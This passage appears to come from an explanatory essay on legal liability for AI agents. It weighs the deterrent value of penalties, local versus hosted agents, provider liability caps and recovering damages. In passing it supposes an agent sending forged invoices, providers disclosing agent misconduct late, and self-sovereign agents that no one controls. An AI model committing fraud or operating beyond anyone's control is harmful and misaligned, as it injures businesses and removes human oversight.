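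A rule on launching agents has to distinguish between launching an agent and writing code that someone else launches. The DeFi Education Fund, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, warned that Storm's conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse, according to Crypto Valley Journal. That overstates the reach of a conviction for running an unlicensed business, but a badly written rule could well deter people from publishing useful software.

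Liability deters only people who expect to be caught. If someone would make $50,000 by launching an agent and has a 5 per cent chance of being identified, the penalty must exceed $1 million for the expected cost to outweigh the gain. Qu and colleagues point out that people who launch agents for ideological or criminal reasons may ignore the law anyway.

### Whether a local owner is easier to hold responsible

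Critics argue that decentralisation weakens accountability because no company is in charge. Supporters of local agents can reply that an agent's owner is easy to identify. The bakery knows the print shop's address and has dealt with its owner for years. If the shop used a hosted agent, the fault might lie with the model, the provider's software or the shop's instructions, and only the provider has the records that would show which. Providers have sometimes disclosed their agents' misconduct months late.

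Hosted providers limit what they will pay, too. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have capped its liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. If the shop itself lost $4,000 through a fault in a $20-a-month service on those terms, it could recover at most $240. The bakery never accepted the terms, so the cap shouldn't bind it, but it would still have to prove that the provider was at fault. The owner of a local agent has even less recourse against its developer, because open-source licences usually disclaim all liability.

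The reply is convincing when the loss is $4,000 and the owner trades under their own name. The bakery can call the shop, and the owner may well pay rather than lose a customer. The reply is much less convincing if the same agent has sent 50 forged invoices, because a shop with $30,000 in assets can pay at most $30,000 of a $200,000 judgment. A large provider could pay in full if a court found it liable.

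Local execution therefore mainly weakens the last step, collecting. Anonymous launchers weaken accountability more because they break the link between the agent and a person. A self-sovereign agent may have no one who still controls it. A wallet alone doesn't break the link to a person, since the print shop's owner is just as easy to find when the shop pays its suppliers in stablecoins.
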